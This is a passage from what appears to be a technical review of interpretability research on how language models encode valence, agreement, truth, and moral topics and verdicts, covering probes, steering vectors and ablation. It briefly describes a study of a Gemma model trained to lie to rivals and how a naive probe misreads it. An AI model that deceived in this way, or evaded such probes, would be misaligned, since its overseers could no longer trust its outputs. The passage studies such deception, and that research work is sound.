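If thick concepts are fused, the shift should vary from pair to pair, and an additive model should leave large interactions. After a researcher erases all the evaluative information, no probe should be able to distinguish new examples of cruelty from similar acts that are not cruel. Burton's analysis predicts that a probe would fail with only the descriptive part but succeed with both parts. A high score for "kind" on a valence direction would not help decide between these views, because a fused concept could also score high.

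The most relevant experiments have tested people and texts, not network activations. Willemsen and Reuter asked 779 English speakers to rate, from 1 to 9, how far a speaker contradicts herself when, for example, she calls behaviour "rude" and then denies that she is saying anything negative about it. Thick terms like "rude" averaged about 6.7. Denying something that a word strictly implies, such as calling an object a couch but denying that one is saying it is furniture, averaged 7.33. Denying something that a statement only suggests, such as saying that Zoe ate some of the cookies but denying that one means she left any, averaged 3.04.

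So people treat the evaluation as nearly part of the word's meaning, rather than something they infer from the conversation. This doesn't settle whether the evaluation can be separated from the description. "Unmarried" is part of the meaning of "bachelor" but is still easy to distinguish from "man". Willemsen and Reuter acknowledge that their result is compatible with evaluation and description being inseparable.

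In the same study, the evaluation was easier to deny for positive terms, which averaged about 6.1, than for negative ones, which averaged about 7.25. This may be because people can easily imagine someone being too honest, but not someone being so cruel that it becomes good. If networks learn the same asymmetry, "honest" might be easier to separate from its evaluation than "cruel".

Valence explains part of what makes thick terms distinctive. *An experimental and computational study of thick terms* (2022) found that a word's valence and the words it appears with in large collections of text both predict how easily people can deny its evaluation. But *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026) compared thick terms with descriptive words of similar valence in English, Dutch and Italian, and people still responded differently to the two kinds of word. A valence direction might therefore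 give "sunny" and "generous" the same score, even though only "generous" expresses approval.

Baumgartner tried to distinguish thick and thin adjectives from descriptive and value-associated ones in Reddit comments. His classifier used two features: the sentiment of the adjective joined to the target by "and", as in "honest and sensitive", and whether the thing described was alive. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common class. Other patterns in text may be more useful, such as the use of "truly" and "really", which Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen suggest in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora* often emphasise the evaluative side of an adjective. A language model trained on such text could learn to tell thick words from value-associated ones without representing the difference as one of valence.

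### Is the overlap a defect?

Researchers who steer models usually treat spillover as interference caused by packing many features into a limited space. Kozlowski and colleagues argue that the overlap accurately reflects how people associate properties, since random interference wouldn't match the correlations in a human survey.

Park and colleagues had used whitening, which rescales a space so that its vectors vary equally in every direction, to limit side effects between concepts. When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the embeddings to reduce the overlap, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. They take this as evidence that the overlap carries real information. It probably does, but whitening also magnifies directions in which the embeddings hardly vary, and these may be mostly noise. Making only the 28 axes orthogonal would be a cleaner test.

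Overlap can also help a network learn. Kozlowski and colleagues cite a classic argument by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart that overlapping representations automatically produce generalisations. If beautiful things are often soft, a network that has learned that something is beautiful can use this as evidence that it is soft.

But an association that holds across many things may not hold for each one. Making a piano more beautiful, for example, does not make it softer. The overlap helps a network predict the properties of something unfamiliar, but it causes problems when a researcher wants to change only one property of something the network has already learned about.

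The problem is less severe than the spillover results suggest. Suppose a network reads goodness along g and softness along s, both of length one, with cosine similarity ρ. The researcher can steer along

u = g − ρs.

Moving along u leaves the softness reading unchanged, since u·s = ρ − ρ = 0. A step of length one along u still moves the goodness reading by √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.95 when ρ = 0.3. With 32 such readings, and a cosine similarity of 0.3 between every pair, a step of length one could still move the goodness reading by 0.85 while keeping the other 31 fixed. When overlaps are this large, careless edits change other readings and ablating g itself does damage, but a researcher who knows which directions the network reads can still make a much cleaner edit.

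The researcher also has to decide which properties to hold fixed. It is straightforward to make a piano seem better while keeping softness fixed. But making a cruel act seem better while keeping the kind–cruel reading fixed assumes that the model can represent the act as equally cruel but less bad, and inseparabilists would say that no such act is possible.

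## Is there one good–bad direction or several?

A kind act, a correct sentence and an expensive watch have different kinds of value, which people rarely confuse. A network could encode each kind along its own direction, or all of them along one. If it used only one, an edit that made its moral judgments harsher would also lower its ratings of grammar.

### An axis for opinions, words and facts

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* that models use one main direction for both what is good and what is true. They gave Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-14B 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asked it to reply A for support or B for opposition. In another version, the model replied with a number from 0 (complete opposition) to 9 (complete support).

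They chose 134 statements so that the model supported about as many as it opposed, recorded the activations just before each reply, and took the first principal component at each layer. The components for the two reply formats were most alike at layer 28 of 48, with a similarity of 0.761. At that layer, the first component accounted for 26.3% of the variance, and a statement's position along it correlated at 0.892 with the model's answer. No other component had a correlation above 0.3.

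Lu and colleagues call this direction the valence-assent axis, where "assent" means agreeing with a claim. The name is based on two comparisons. They first had the model classify words such as "gain" and "loss" as positive or negative, and took the first component of those activations as a valence axis. The words' positions on this axis and the valence-assent axis had a correlation of 0.964. They then had the model judge whether statements such as "'a' comes before 'b'" were right or wrong, and built a truth axis in the same way. The correlation with the valence-assent axis was 0.995 for these statements and 0.988 for sums such as 1 + 2 = 4.

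Steering along the axis made the model more likely to call news headlines positive. The axis came from opinions, and the headline test used the replies M and N instead of A and B, so the effect doesn't depend on one topic or one pair of letters. In another test, the model chose between two words that followed a row of Xs instead of a question. Steering shifted its choice towards the better word in pairs like "correct" and "incorrect" (a slope of 0.795), but had no clear effect on neutral pairs like "banana" and "apple" (0.03). The neutral result is less informative because neither word is better, so shifts in opposite directions in different pairs would cancel out in the average.

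The most striking effects were on reasoning. In one task, the model had to explain its thinking before saying whether "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically. When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-32B strongly towards agreement, it wrote that "i" comes before "h" and concluded that "ice" comes before "house". They call this a coherent hallucination, because the false conclusion follows from a false premise. Steering ran from −1 to 1, and each unit of steering against the truth multiplied the odds of a coherent hallucination, relative to sound reasoning, by about 11 on alphabetical questions and 19 on general knowledge.

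Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis makes a model construct reasons to fit a verdict. But their method adds the axis at every token, which may also push each step of the reasoning towards agreement, even if the model has not already reached a verdict.

These results held in eight instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from four developers. In every model, steering along the axis shifted opinions and sentiment judgments and produced more coherent hallucinations.

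### Why correlated readings can come from different axes

A correlation of 0.995 makes it sound as if the model uses the same direction for opinions and alphabetical facts. When Lu and colleagues compared the axes themselves, however, the similarity was only 0.640 for truth and 0.556 for valence. (They correlated the entries of the two vectors, which gives nearly the same number as cosine similarity.) All eight models have this gap:

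| Model | Same opinions, two reply formats: axes | Opinion and valence: readings | Opinion and valence: axes | Opinion and truth: readings | Opinion and truth: axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.748 | 0.991 | 0.617 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.743 | 0.873 | 0.327 | 0.947 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.852 | 0.992 | 0.684 | 0.989 | 0.660 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.755 | 0.985 | 0.555 | 0.741 | 0.382 |
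| Gemma 2 9B | 0.703 | 0.993 | 0.677 | 0.950 | 0.511 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.761 | 0.964 | 0.556 | 0.995 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.731 | 0.861 | 0.473 | 0.994 | 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.779 | 0.950 | 0.595 | 0.988 | 0.606 |

The two measures differ because the correlation between readings depends on the data. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the readings along directions a and b have a correlation of

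a·Σb / √((a·Σa)(b·Σb)).

Cosine similarity is the same formula without Σ. Suppose activations have three uncorrelated entries with variances of 100, 1 and 1. The directions a = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and b = (0.6, 0, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.36, but their readings have a correlation of 36/36.64, or about 0.98, because the entry they share varies far more than the others.

High correlations are especially easy to get when the data fall into two groups. Suppose a and b each put the average good word ten within-group standard deviations above the average bad word, and have nothing else in common. The two readings are uncorrelated among the good words alone, but across equal numbers of good and bad words their correlation is 25/26, or about 0.96.

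Lu and colleagues' words and statements each fall into two groups, so the correlations show that an axis built from opinions also separates good words from bad and true statements from false. They are much weaker evidence that the axes rank two good words in the same order. Correlating the readings within each group would test that.

The right measure depends on whether the aim is to read the network's activations or to steer them. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, used the formula with Σ to predict how well a probe trained on one data set would work on another. It accounted for at least 93% of the variation in every condition, while ordinary cosine similarity accounted for as little as 6%. For steering, the plain dot product matters instead. Moving one unit along the valence axis in Qwen2.5-14B changes the reading on the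 opinion axis by about 0.56, whatever the data. A researcher who first removed the part shared with the opinion axis could still move the valence reading 83% as far without changing the opinion reading.

An overlap of 0.56 or 0.64 is still very large for a space with thousands of dimensions. It is also fairly close to the most one could expect, since even the same opinions gave only 0.761 across the two reply formats. In Qwen2.5-3B, the axis for A/B opinions was more similar to the axis for alphabetical facts (0.804) than to the axis for the same opinions on the 0–9 scale (0.748). Opinions about abortion share no content with facts about the alphabet, but both tasks required a choice between agreeing and disagreeing, so the axis may partly encode that choice.

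### Is the axis about goodness or agreement?

An axis built from Lu and colleagues' two-option tasks with a question might encode "yes" rather than "good", because the good end in each task is also the affirmative answer (support, positive or right). The affirmative option also came first in every such prompt, so the order of the options could contribute to the axis too.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly such a coincidence can mislead. In a simple game, a model should tell an ally the value of a secret bit (0 or 1) and tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the true value and the required answer always match, so a probe trained only on those trials could be detecting either. In a Gemma model trained to lie to rivals, this probe had an AUC of 0.006 on trials with rivals, ranking them almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000,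 so the true value was still decodable.

The same approach would work for goodness. In half the prompts, a researcher could ask whether a word is positive, and in the other half whether it is negative, with random letters standing for "yes" and "no". "Gain" would score high on a valence axis for both questions, but on an agreement axis it would score high for the first and low for the second.

Negated questions can also separate a model's judgment from its "yes" or "no". In *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), models judged people's behaviour in short stories. Negating the question, as in "Do you not agree with what X did?", hardly changed the judgments they wrote out in sentences (median correlation 0.94). But the correlation between their "yes" or "no" answers and human judgments fell from 0.60 to 0.25.

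Lu and colleagues' own results give some support to the agreement reading. On the alphabetical statements, values along the axis predicted the model's answers better than they predicted the truth in seven of the eight models. For Gemma 2 9B, which was right only 51% of the time, the AUC was 1.000 for its answers and 0.706 for the truth. When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B towards agreement on the "ice" and "house" question, it correctly reasoned that "house" comes first but still answered "right", as if the steering had changed only the answer.

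However, the axis can't simply represent the upcoming answer in every model. Qwen2.5-72B answered 78% of the alphabetical questions correctly, but the axis tracked the truth (AUC 0.999) more closely than the model's own answers (AUC 0.938). The choices between two words are also hard to explain as agreement, because there was no question to agree with and the researchers balanced the order of the words. But some of the pairs, such as "support" and "oppose", are about agreement. Comparing them with pairs such as "healthy" and "unhealthy" would show how much of the effect is about goodness more broadly.

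Another of their experiments could help settle the matter. They asked models to evaluate 30 controversial statements in a few sentences, and steering shifted the conclusions from opposition to support. One statement was "Unpaid internships should be banned". Agreeing with it means condemning unpaid internships, so steering towards agreement should have the opposite effect to steering towards a good opinion of them. The published analysis pools all 30 statements, but the researchers could test which kind of steering occurred by separating the statements that condemn their subject from those that approve of it.

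Where in the text a direction is read also matters. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared truth directions from bare statements with those from prompts that asked "Is the following correct?" and ended with a cue to answer. The directions differed, but without the cue they were very similar. Changing the final punctuation mark had little effect. So a direction read just before an answer, where Lu and colleagues read theirs, probably contains something specific to answering.

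Other evidence of a link between good and true doesn't depend on yes-or-no questions. For example, true claims score higher than false ones on the preference vector. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B, using activations averaged over the text instead of those just before an answer. For the ethical kind, descriptions of good behaviour, such as telling a jury the correct information, counted as true, and descriptions of bad behaviour counted as false. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds, which also included facts and logic, worked well on the others.

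Besides this shared direction, there were others specific to particular kinds of truth. When Ying and colleagues removed the directions that worked for every kind and trained new probes on one kind at a time, the probes still worked on that kind, but their accuracy on the others dropped towards chance. Steering along the specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general one made its performance slightly worse. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar gap between reading a direction with a probe and steering along it.

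### Morality, grammar and price

Lu and colleagues mostly compared tasks in which only one kind of value varied. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) varied two kinds in the same sentences. They took 17 actions, from donating a kidney to a stranger to attacking a crowded venue, and wrote two sets of 68 sentences. One set described each action with four levels of grammatical error. The other described each action in four versions, with background objects at different prices. For example, the kidney donor notices a $25 Casio on the nurse's wrist in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another.

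People rated morality and grammar almost independently. With 41 ratings for each sentence, the average ratings for the two had a correlation of only 0.05. Morality also had a correlation of 0.05 with the objects' actual prices. In Qwen2.5-7B's ratings, however, morality had a correlation of 0.46 with grammar and 0.73 with price. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning children a grammar score of −3.77. It gave a sentence about funding clean water 9.29, despite the grammatical error in "my retirement saving".

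In Qwen2.5-7B, the influence ran almost entirely from morality to the other kinds of value. The model's moral ratings closely matched people's (correlation 0.97) and did not vary with grammar or price. Its price ratings correlated much more strongly with morality than with actual prices (at most 0.30).

Rarity in text explains little of the link between moral and grammar ratings. Bad sentences and bad acts could both get low ratings because they are rare, so Cho and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. Perplexity was clearly correlated with grammar ratings (−0.589) but only weakly with moral ones (−0.149). They report that morality and grammar remained strongly correlated after controlling for perplexity. The paper prints this correlation as .0491, evidently a misprint for 0.491, since the other correlations imply about 0.47. The correlation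 was still 0.40 when they used new sentences with matched perplexity at each level of grammar.

Many models didn't have the problem, or had only half of it:

| Model | Grammar ratings and human morality | Grammar ratings and human grammar | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and actual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
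| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.07 | 0.96 | −0.03 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

In Gemma 3 27B, morality affected grammar ratings but had no clear effect on price ratings, while in Qwen3 32B it was the other way round. If all three kinds of value used one direction, the two effects should appear together. Cho and colleagues also found almost no relationship between model size and the strength of either effect, so they conclude that a shortage of dimensions does not cause these effects. They suspect the cause is the many senses of words like "good" in the training text.

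Some of the price effect may come from ambiguous wording. The question was about "the value of the purchasable good involved in the scenario", and both "value" and "good" also have moral senses. Researchers can check for overlap in the model's activations without asking it for a rating.

### The geometry from layer to layer

Cho and colleagues built a morality vector from the difference in means between 48 good acts and 48 bad ones. They also made a grammar vector from correct and incorrect sentences, and a price vector from expensive and cheap objects. The morality vector's readings matched people's ratings of 464 other scenarios. None of the three vectors tracked unrelated properties such as the size of animals.

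In Qwen2.5-7B, readings along the morality and grammar vectors were most strongly correlated at layer 21 (0.75). This model also showed the asymmetry, in that grammar readings depended on both grammar and morality, while morality readings depended only on morality.

Price readings had a correlation of 0.37 with morality at layer 9, but −0.80 at layer 17. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral-Small-24B also had negative correlations in their middle layers. Yet all three models gave objects higher price ratings when the act was good, so the correlation at one layer does not predict even the sign of the effect on behaviour. Later layers may represent price along a different direction. Or the price vector, which came from names of objects such as "superyacht" and "paper airplane", may measure something different in a full sentence.

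Readings were also correlated in base models, so the overlap doesn't require post-training, but post-training can change it greatly. In Mistral-Small-24B, the correlation between morality and price readings at layer 18 differed by 1.31 between the base and instruction-tuned versions. A difference above 1 means the two correlations had opposite signs.

### What happened when researchers reversed the morality vector

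To find out whether moral information was distorting the other ratings, Cho and colleagues edited the activations at one layer at a time. Ordinary directional ablation didn't give reliable results in their validation tests, so they subtracted twice as much:

h′ = h − 2(h·v)v.

They call this double ablation, but it doesn't remove the morality reading. It reverses it, so that a reading of 3 becomes −3.

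In Qwen2.5-7B, reversing the morality vector in the middle layers lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. It also raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. The model's grammar ratings moved closer to people's, by an amount that varied between layers. Its ratings of animal size, the temperature of US states and the wetness of weather did not change consistently. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral-Small-24B gave similar results.

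It is not obvious why a reversal should help. Suppose a model's price rating is

price + 2 × morality,

where the two are uncorrelated and vary equally. The rating then has a correlation of 1/√5, or 0.45, with price. If all of the moral influence ran through v, reversing it would give price − 2 × morality, which has exactly the same correlation with price. But if only half of the influence ran through v, reversing that half would cancel the other half and leave price alone. Ordinary ablation would remove only the half that ran through v.

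The moral ratings also suggest that v carries only part of the moral information. If v carried all of it, reversing v should have changed the correlation from 0.92 to about −0.92. The correlation fell only to 0.68, so the model must have got most of the information from other directions, or later layers must have restored it.

### How the two studies fit together

Both studies found that different kinds of value share part of their encoding. The axes in Lu and colleagues' study are only partly similar, so much of their structure could be separate, and the double ablation shows that some of this separate structure affects behaviour. If price and morality shared a single direction, reversing it should have damaged both ratings. Price ratings improved instead, so the model must have contained usable price information that moral information was obscuring.

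Other work also points to several directions. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) looked for a valence axis in 14 language models and found a close match with human valence ratings in all six sizes of Qwen3 and in Mistral-7B. The paper notes that other directions also carry sentiment. A model can even represent one kind of good along different directions at different depths. In *The Value Axis*, the direction for being on the right track generalized to 25 criteria not used to build it, with an AUC above 0.95, but the directions before layer 13 were nearly orthogonal to those after it.

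The agreement reading might explain what different kinds of value share. In Cho and colleagues' prompts, higher numbers always meant better or more valuable, so a moral act might push the model towards a favourable reply to any question. Reversing the price scale, so that −10 means expensive, would test this. If a good act still raised the number, making the watch seem cheaper, the shared signal would be about the reply. If it lowered the number, the model would be treating the watch itself as more valuable. The overlap also appears in sentences that the model was not rating, which suggests that the reply can't be the whole explanation.

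## Do models encode a moral verdict apart from the moral topic?

Cho and colleagues built their morality vector from good acts and bad ones, so it concerns whether an act is right or wrong. Other researchers have found "moral directions" by contrasting different things. Such a direction could track whether a text concerns morality at all (its topic), which part of morality it concerns (its domain), or whether the act is right or wrong (the verdict). Each property needs its own contrast:

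| Property | One sentence | Contrasting sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | He mocked a crying child. | He photographed a snowy hill. |
| Domain | He mocked a crying child. (care) | He sold his team's plans to its rivals. (loyalty) |
| Verdict | He mocked a crying child. | He comforted a crying child. |

The direction a researcher finds depends on which sentences are compared. Suppose a network's activations have two coordinates, (topic, verdict), with (0, 0) for a neutral sentence, (1, −1) for one about mocking a child and (1, 1) for one about comforting a child. Subtracting mocking from comforting gives (0, 2), which contains only verdict. Subtracting the neutral sentence from the average of the two moral sentences gives (1, 0), which contains only topic. But if all the moral sentences describe wrongdoing, subtracting neutral text gives (1, −1), which mixes the two, and the researcher can't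 tell whether the direction detects morality or badness.

### From "don't" to "do" in BERT

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) found an early example of a verdict direction in BERT. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions such as "Should I lie?", averaged the sentence vectors over several wordings, and ran PCA on the results. The first component accounted for 25.64% of the variance and ordered actions from things one shouldn't do to things one should. Any phrase can be scored by its position along this component, scaled so that "kill people" is at −1.

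The scores correlated with answers from a group of students and a group recruited online. PCA did not use those answers, but the researchers had chosen verbs that an earlier study had scored as positive, neutral or negative, so the contrast was already in the data. The bad actions were also unpleasant, so the component could be largely a sentiment direction.

A list of verbs isn't enough, because context significantly changed the students' judgments. Of the 117 yes-or-no questions they answered, 23 were about bare actions such as "kill" and 82 added context, as in "kill time". BERT's direction also scored phrases with context, but killing time isn't a kind of killing, so the network could score the two differently just by distinguishing their meanings. Having a gun is a better test because the act stays the same when the context changes. BERT's score for it remained negative across contexts,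 which matched the students' views.

Fitz (2023), in *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?*, warned that simple linear projections like this one can be very misleading because they discard the shape of the space. Fitz studied sentence vectors of 1,536 numbers from a model based on GPT-3.5. Fitz still began by projecting these vectors onto a fairness direction, made by adding and subtracting the vectors for ten short phrases, such as "it was beneficial" and "it was harmful". The next steps were to sort fair and unfair sentences into overlapping bands along this direction, cluster the sentences within each band using all 1,536 numbers, and link clusters that shared a sentence. The resulting graph had a fair part and an unfair part, which met only at a cluster of ambiguous sentences.

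Fitz takes this as evidence that the model developed a moral dimension, but the method partly guarantees the result. Two clusters can share a sentence only if their bands overlap, so a clearly fair cluster cannot link directly to a clearly unfair one. The better evidence is the linear result that positions along the direction resembled human judgments of fairness. The direction also contrasts joy with sadness and reward with prison, so it may separate pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones as much as fair from unfair.

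### Directions for moral domains

Much of the later work uses moral foundations theory, which divides morality into foundations such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for these foundations in seven base models and seven instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a play. At each layer, they took the average activation for each foundation's scenarios and subtracted the average for breaches of social convention.

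The moral and conventional scenarios in this contrast both describe behaviour that people might object to, so the vectors mainly encode which domain a scenario belongs to. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that steering along the care vector changes how much a response is about care. The vectors could still partly encode badness, since people usually judge cruelty more harshly than bad manners. The researchers found no consistent difference in sentiment between the wording of the moral and conventional scenarios, but the acts described could still differ in how wrong they are.

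To compare the vectors with human moral perception, they projected onto them Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, each vector at its best layer separated posts about its foundation from non-moral posts, but only modestly. The median AUC ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement with the human labels grew steadily through the layers of Qwen2.5-7B, but in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B the vectors put the posts in the wrong order in 33% of layers, averaged over the foundations.

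Some moral foundations are more distinct than others. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, and sanctity was far from the other foundations in 12. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although moral foundations theory groups fairness with care.

Yu and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to break the activations down into features. They picked the ten features most similar to each foundation's vector and examined the web text that activated them most. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the care features included one for graphic descriptions of suffering and another for practical advice on health and safety. These two features have opposite valence but the same domain. Some features were barely moral, such as an authority feature that responded to job titles like "assistant professor".

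Steering along the vectors changed the models' answers to a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the foundation's score rose or fell almost in proportion to the steering strength. This success rate is somewhat inflated because the researchers searched every layer for the one with the strongest suitable response. A model could also score higher just by becoming more agreeable. A further test, on a different questionnaire, corrected for such general shifts. Steering from authority towards care moved each of six measures of personal values in the predicted direction in 10 or 11 of the 14 models, but moved political self-description as predicted in only four.

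The vectors work in base models, so instruction tuning did not create them, but it changed them differently in each developer's models. It made care more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B, sanctity more distinct in Mistral-7B, and all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B. It also reduced the share of Llama-3.1-8B's layers with the wrong order from 33% to 4%. After tuning, a steering vector a fifth as long as a typical activation moved that model's questionnaire scores by about 0.28 points on a five-point scale, up from 0.08 before. In the Qwen models, tuning made steering two to four times weaker.

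### Six probes for moral topic

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of six foundations (the five above plus liberty) at every layer of three base models. Each probe had to distinguish 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones matched for length, structure and subject. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, every probe classified at least 14 of its 16 test sentences correctly at every layer.

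These probes detect whether a sentence concerns a particular moral foundation, such as care. The sentences are labeled by foundation but not as right or wrong, so a care probe could give the same high score to a kind act and a cruel one. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model encodes a moral verdict.

The six directions are distinct but related, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.26 in the more reliable layers. One can think of each direction as having a shared part of length √0.26, or about 0.51, and a larger part of its own. The similarity was only 0.06 before training and peaked at 0.34 early in training, so the network learned the shared part.

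Reblitz-Richardson argues that the shared part is specific to morality. Six probes for other properties, including sentiment, tense and grammaticality, were built in the same way and had an average similarity of 0.013, so probes built this way don't always overlap. But tense and sentiment have little to do with each other, whereas care and loyalty are both moral subjects. Probes for six branches of medicine might overlap as much as the moral probes do. The shared part could also be emotional intensity, and Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control that would test this.

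The directions also depend heavily on the sentences used to find them. Reblitz-Richardson computed them again in OLMo-2 7B, using difference of means on 30 scenarios written by psychologists. For the same foundation, the directions from the two data sets had similarities of only 0.07 to 0.21. Within the original data set, directions for different foundations had an average similarity of 0.41, computed by the same method but at a different layer. Much of the mismatch may be noise, since the new data set had only five scenarios for each foundation, but these directions are still far from universal markers of care or loyalty.

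The study also covers dilemmas, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony. Probes separated dilemmas from neutral text. On average, about 12% of a dilemma's probe direction (measured by squared length) lay in the plane spanned by the directions for its two foundations, such as care and authority, compared with 4.4% for unrelated pairs of foundations. The two foundations contributed about equally, which Reblitz-Richardson interprets as the model representing the conflict itself and not a verdict. But because the probes contrasted dilemmas with neutral text, they would have missed a verdict even if the model encoded one. Finding one would require contrasting dilemmas that the model resolves one way with those it resolves the other way.

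Some preliminary steering and ablation experiments had effects specific to each moral foundation, but they did not include random directions as a control. An earlier study by the same author, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), found that interventions on a 7B model did not have the most effect at the layers where moral content was easiest to read.

### Directions and components for verdicts

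Shi (2026, *Rule vs. Consequence*) looked for an encoded verdict within moral text. Shi took scenarios from existing collections that label acts as acceptable or unacceptable, and framed questions about them in terms of either a rule or the consequences. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one direction tracked the verdict (correlations of 0.86 to 0.91) and another tracked the framing of the question.

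Readings along the two directions were almost uncorrelated, but this doesn't support Shi's conclusion that the directions are orthogonal. The data contained equal numbers of all four combinations of verdict and framing, so accurate probes for verdict and framing would give nearly uncorrelated readings even if their directions overlapped. Steering suggests that the two directions are linked. Among acceptable acts, pushing along the framing direction multiplied the odds of "acceptable" over "unacceptable" by about 9 on average, while pushing against the verdict direction at the same strength divided them by only about 3.

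The verdict direction may also not reflect Qwen2.5-7B's own judgment, because the verdict probe matched the labels on 100% of the test items, while the model's answers matched them on only about 61%. The model may encode information that doesn't affect its answers, or the probe may rely on differences in wording between acceptable and unacceptable items. Shi reports that word counts alone identified the framing perfectly on the same test set, but gives no such baseline for the verdict.

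The best evidence that models can encode a moral verdict separately from its domain comes from *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026). They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by one to three tokens, such as "comforting" and "mocking" a crying child. Other pairs differ in wisdom or politeness instead of morally, such as inspecting a tent before a camping trip versus forgetting it, or greeting a host versus avoiding them. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 passed.

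The researchers had already used separate moral pairs to find the ten attention heads in each of 14 models that most affected moral answers. (An attention head is one of the units that copy information between tokens.) To measure a head's effect e_h on a new pair, they ran the worse phrase, replaced the head's output with its output for the better phrase, and recorded how far the answer moved towards words like "acceptable". They then computed the head's share of the total:

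share_h = |e_h| / Σ|e_k|,

where the sum covers all the heads in the model. If the ten heads were specialised for morality, their combined share should be larger for moral pairs than for pairs about prudence, manners, taste or evidence. The ratio was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "is morally" and 0.90 when it ended in "is".

The models depend on these heads. Removing them reduced the preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter, for both moral and other standards. On 400 scenarios from an existing ethics benchmark, removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%. Removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

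The models also encode which standard applies. When asked what a phrase was "a matter of", their answers matched those of the human raters 81% to 92% of the time. In seven of the eight models tested, removing or replacing the direction for the moral standard weakened moral preferences by 2% to 11%, and other preferences by less or not at all. So information about which standard applies has a small effect on the verdict, which depends mostly on parts of the network that serve every standard.

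This supports the idea that models separate verdict from topic, but the verdict isn't specifically moral. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share for phrases about good or bad things happening to someone, which describe no conduct to judge. Liga and colleagues also found a single direction that shifted moral, non-moral and purely descriptive judgments in all 14 models. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that opinions, words and facts share part of an axis.

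Liga and colleagues also found that features that seem moral may only be detecting a particular word. In one model, 91 features responded strongly to moral prompts ending in "morally" (0.150 on average) but hardly at all when "typically" replaced that word (0.007). On neutral prompts, their response rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the prompt ended in "morally".

### The same act in different circumstances

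In most of these experiments, the act changes along with the verdict, so a fixed value for each act ("good" for comforting, "bad" for mocking) could explain the results. A stricter test keeps the act the same and changes whether it is right, for example by comparing a lie told to save lives with one told to avoid embarrassment.

Some of Liga and colleagues' pairs come close, because they differ only in the purpose or reason at the end of the phrase, but the main results pool them with pairs in which the verb changes. Shi wrote ten scenarios in which the act and circumstances stay the same but the correct answer depends on whether the question is about rules or consequences. Shi used these scenarios to test steering along the framing direction, not whether the verdict reading reversed.

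When only an act's purpose changes, a probe could still be responding to pleasant phrases such as "save lives". Pairing each of two acts with each of two places would solve this. Cutting someone open is acceptable in an operating theatre but not in a car park, while smoking is acceptable in a car park but not in an operating theatre. If a probe only adds a value for the act to a value for the place, its scores for the two acceptable combinations must have the same total as its scores for the two unacceptable ones, because each total includes both acts and both places once. The probe therefore can't score both acceptable combinations above both unacceptable ones. If a verdict direction found on other acts ranked them this way, the network must have combined the act with its circumstances to reach a verdict.

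## Is recognising harm separate from refusing?

When someone asks a chat model how to make a bomb, the model may represent what a bomb is, judge the request harmful and refuse. That judgment should cause the refusal, so researchers can use refusal to test whether recognition, judgment and action are separate inside the network.

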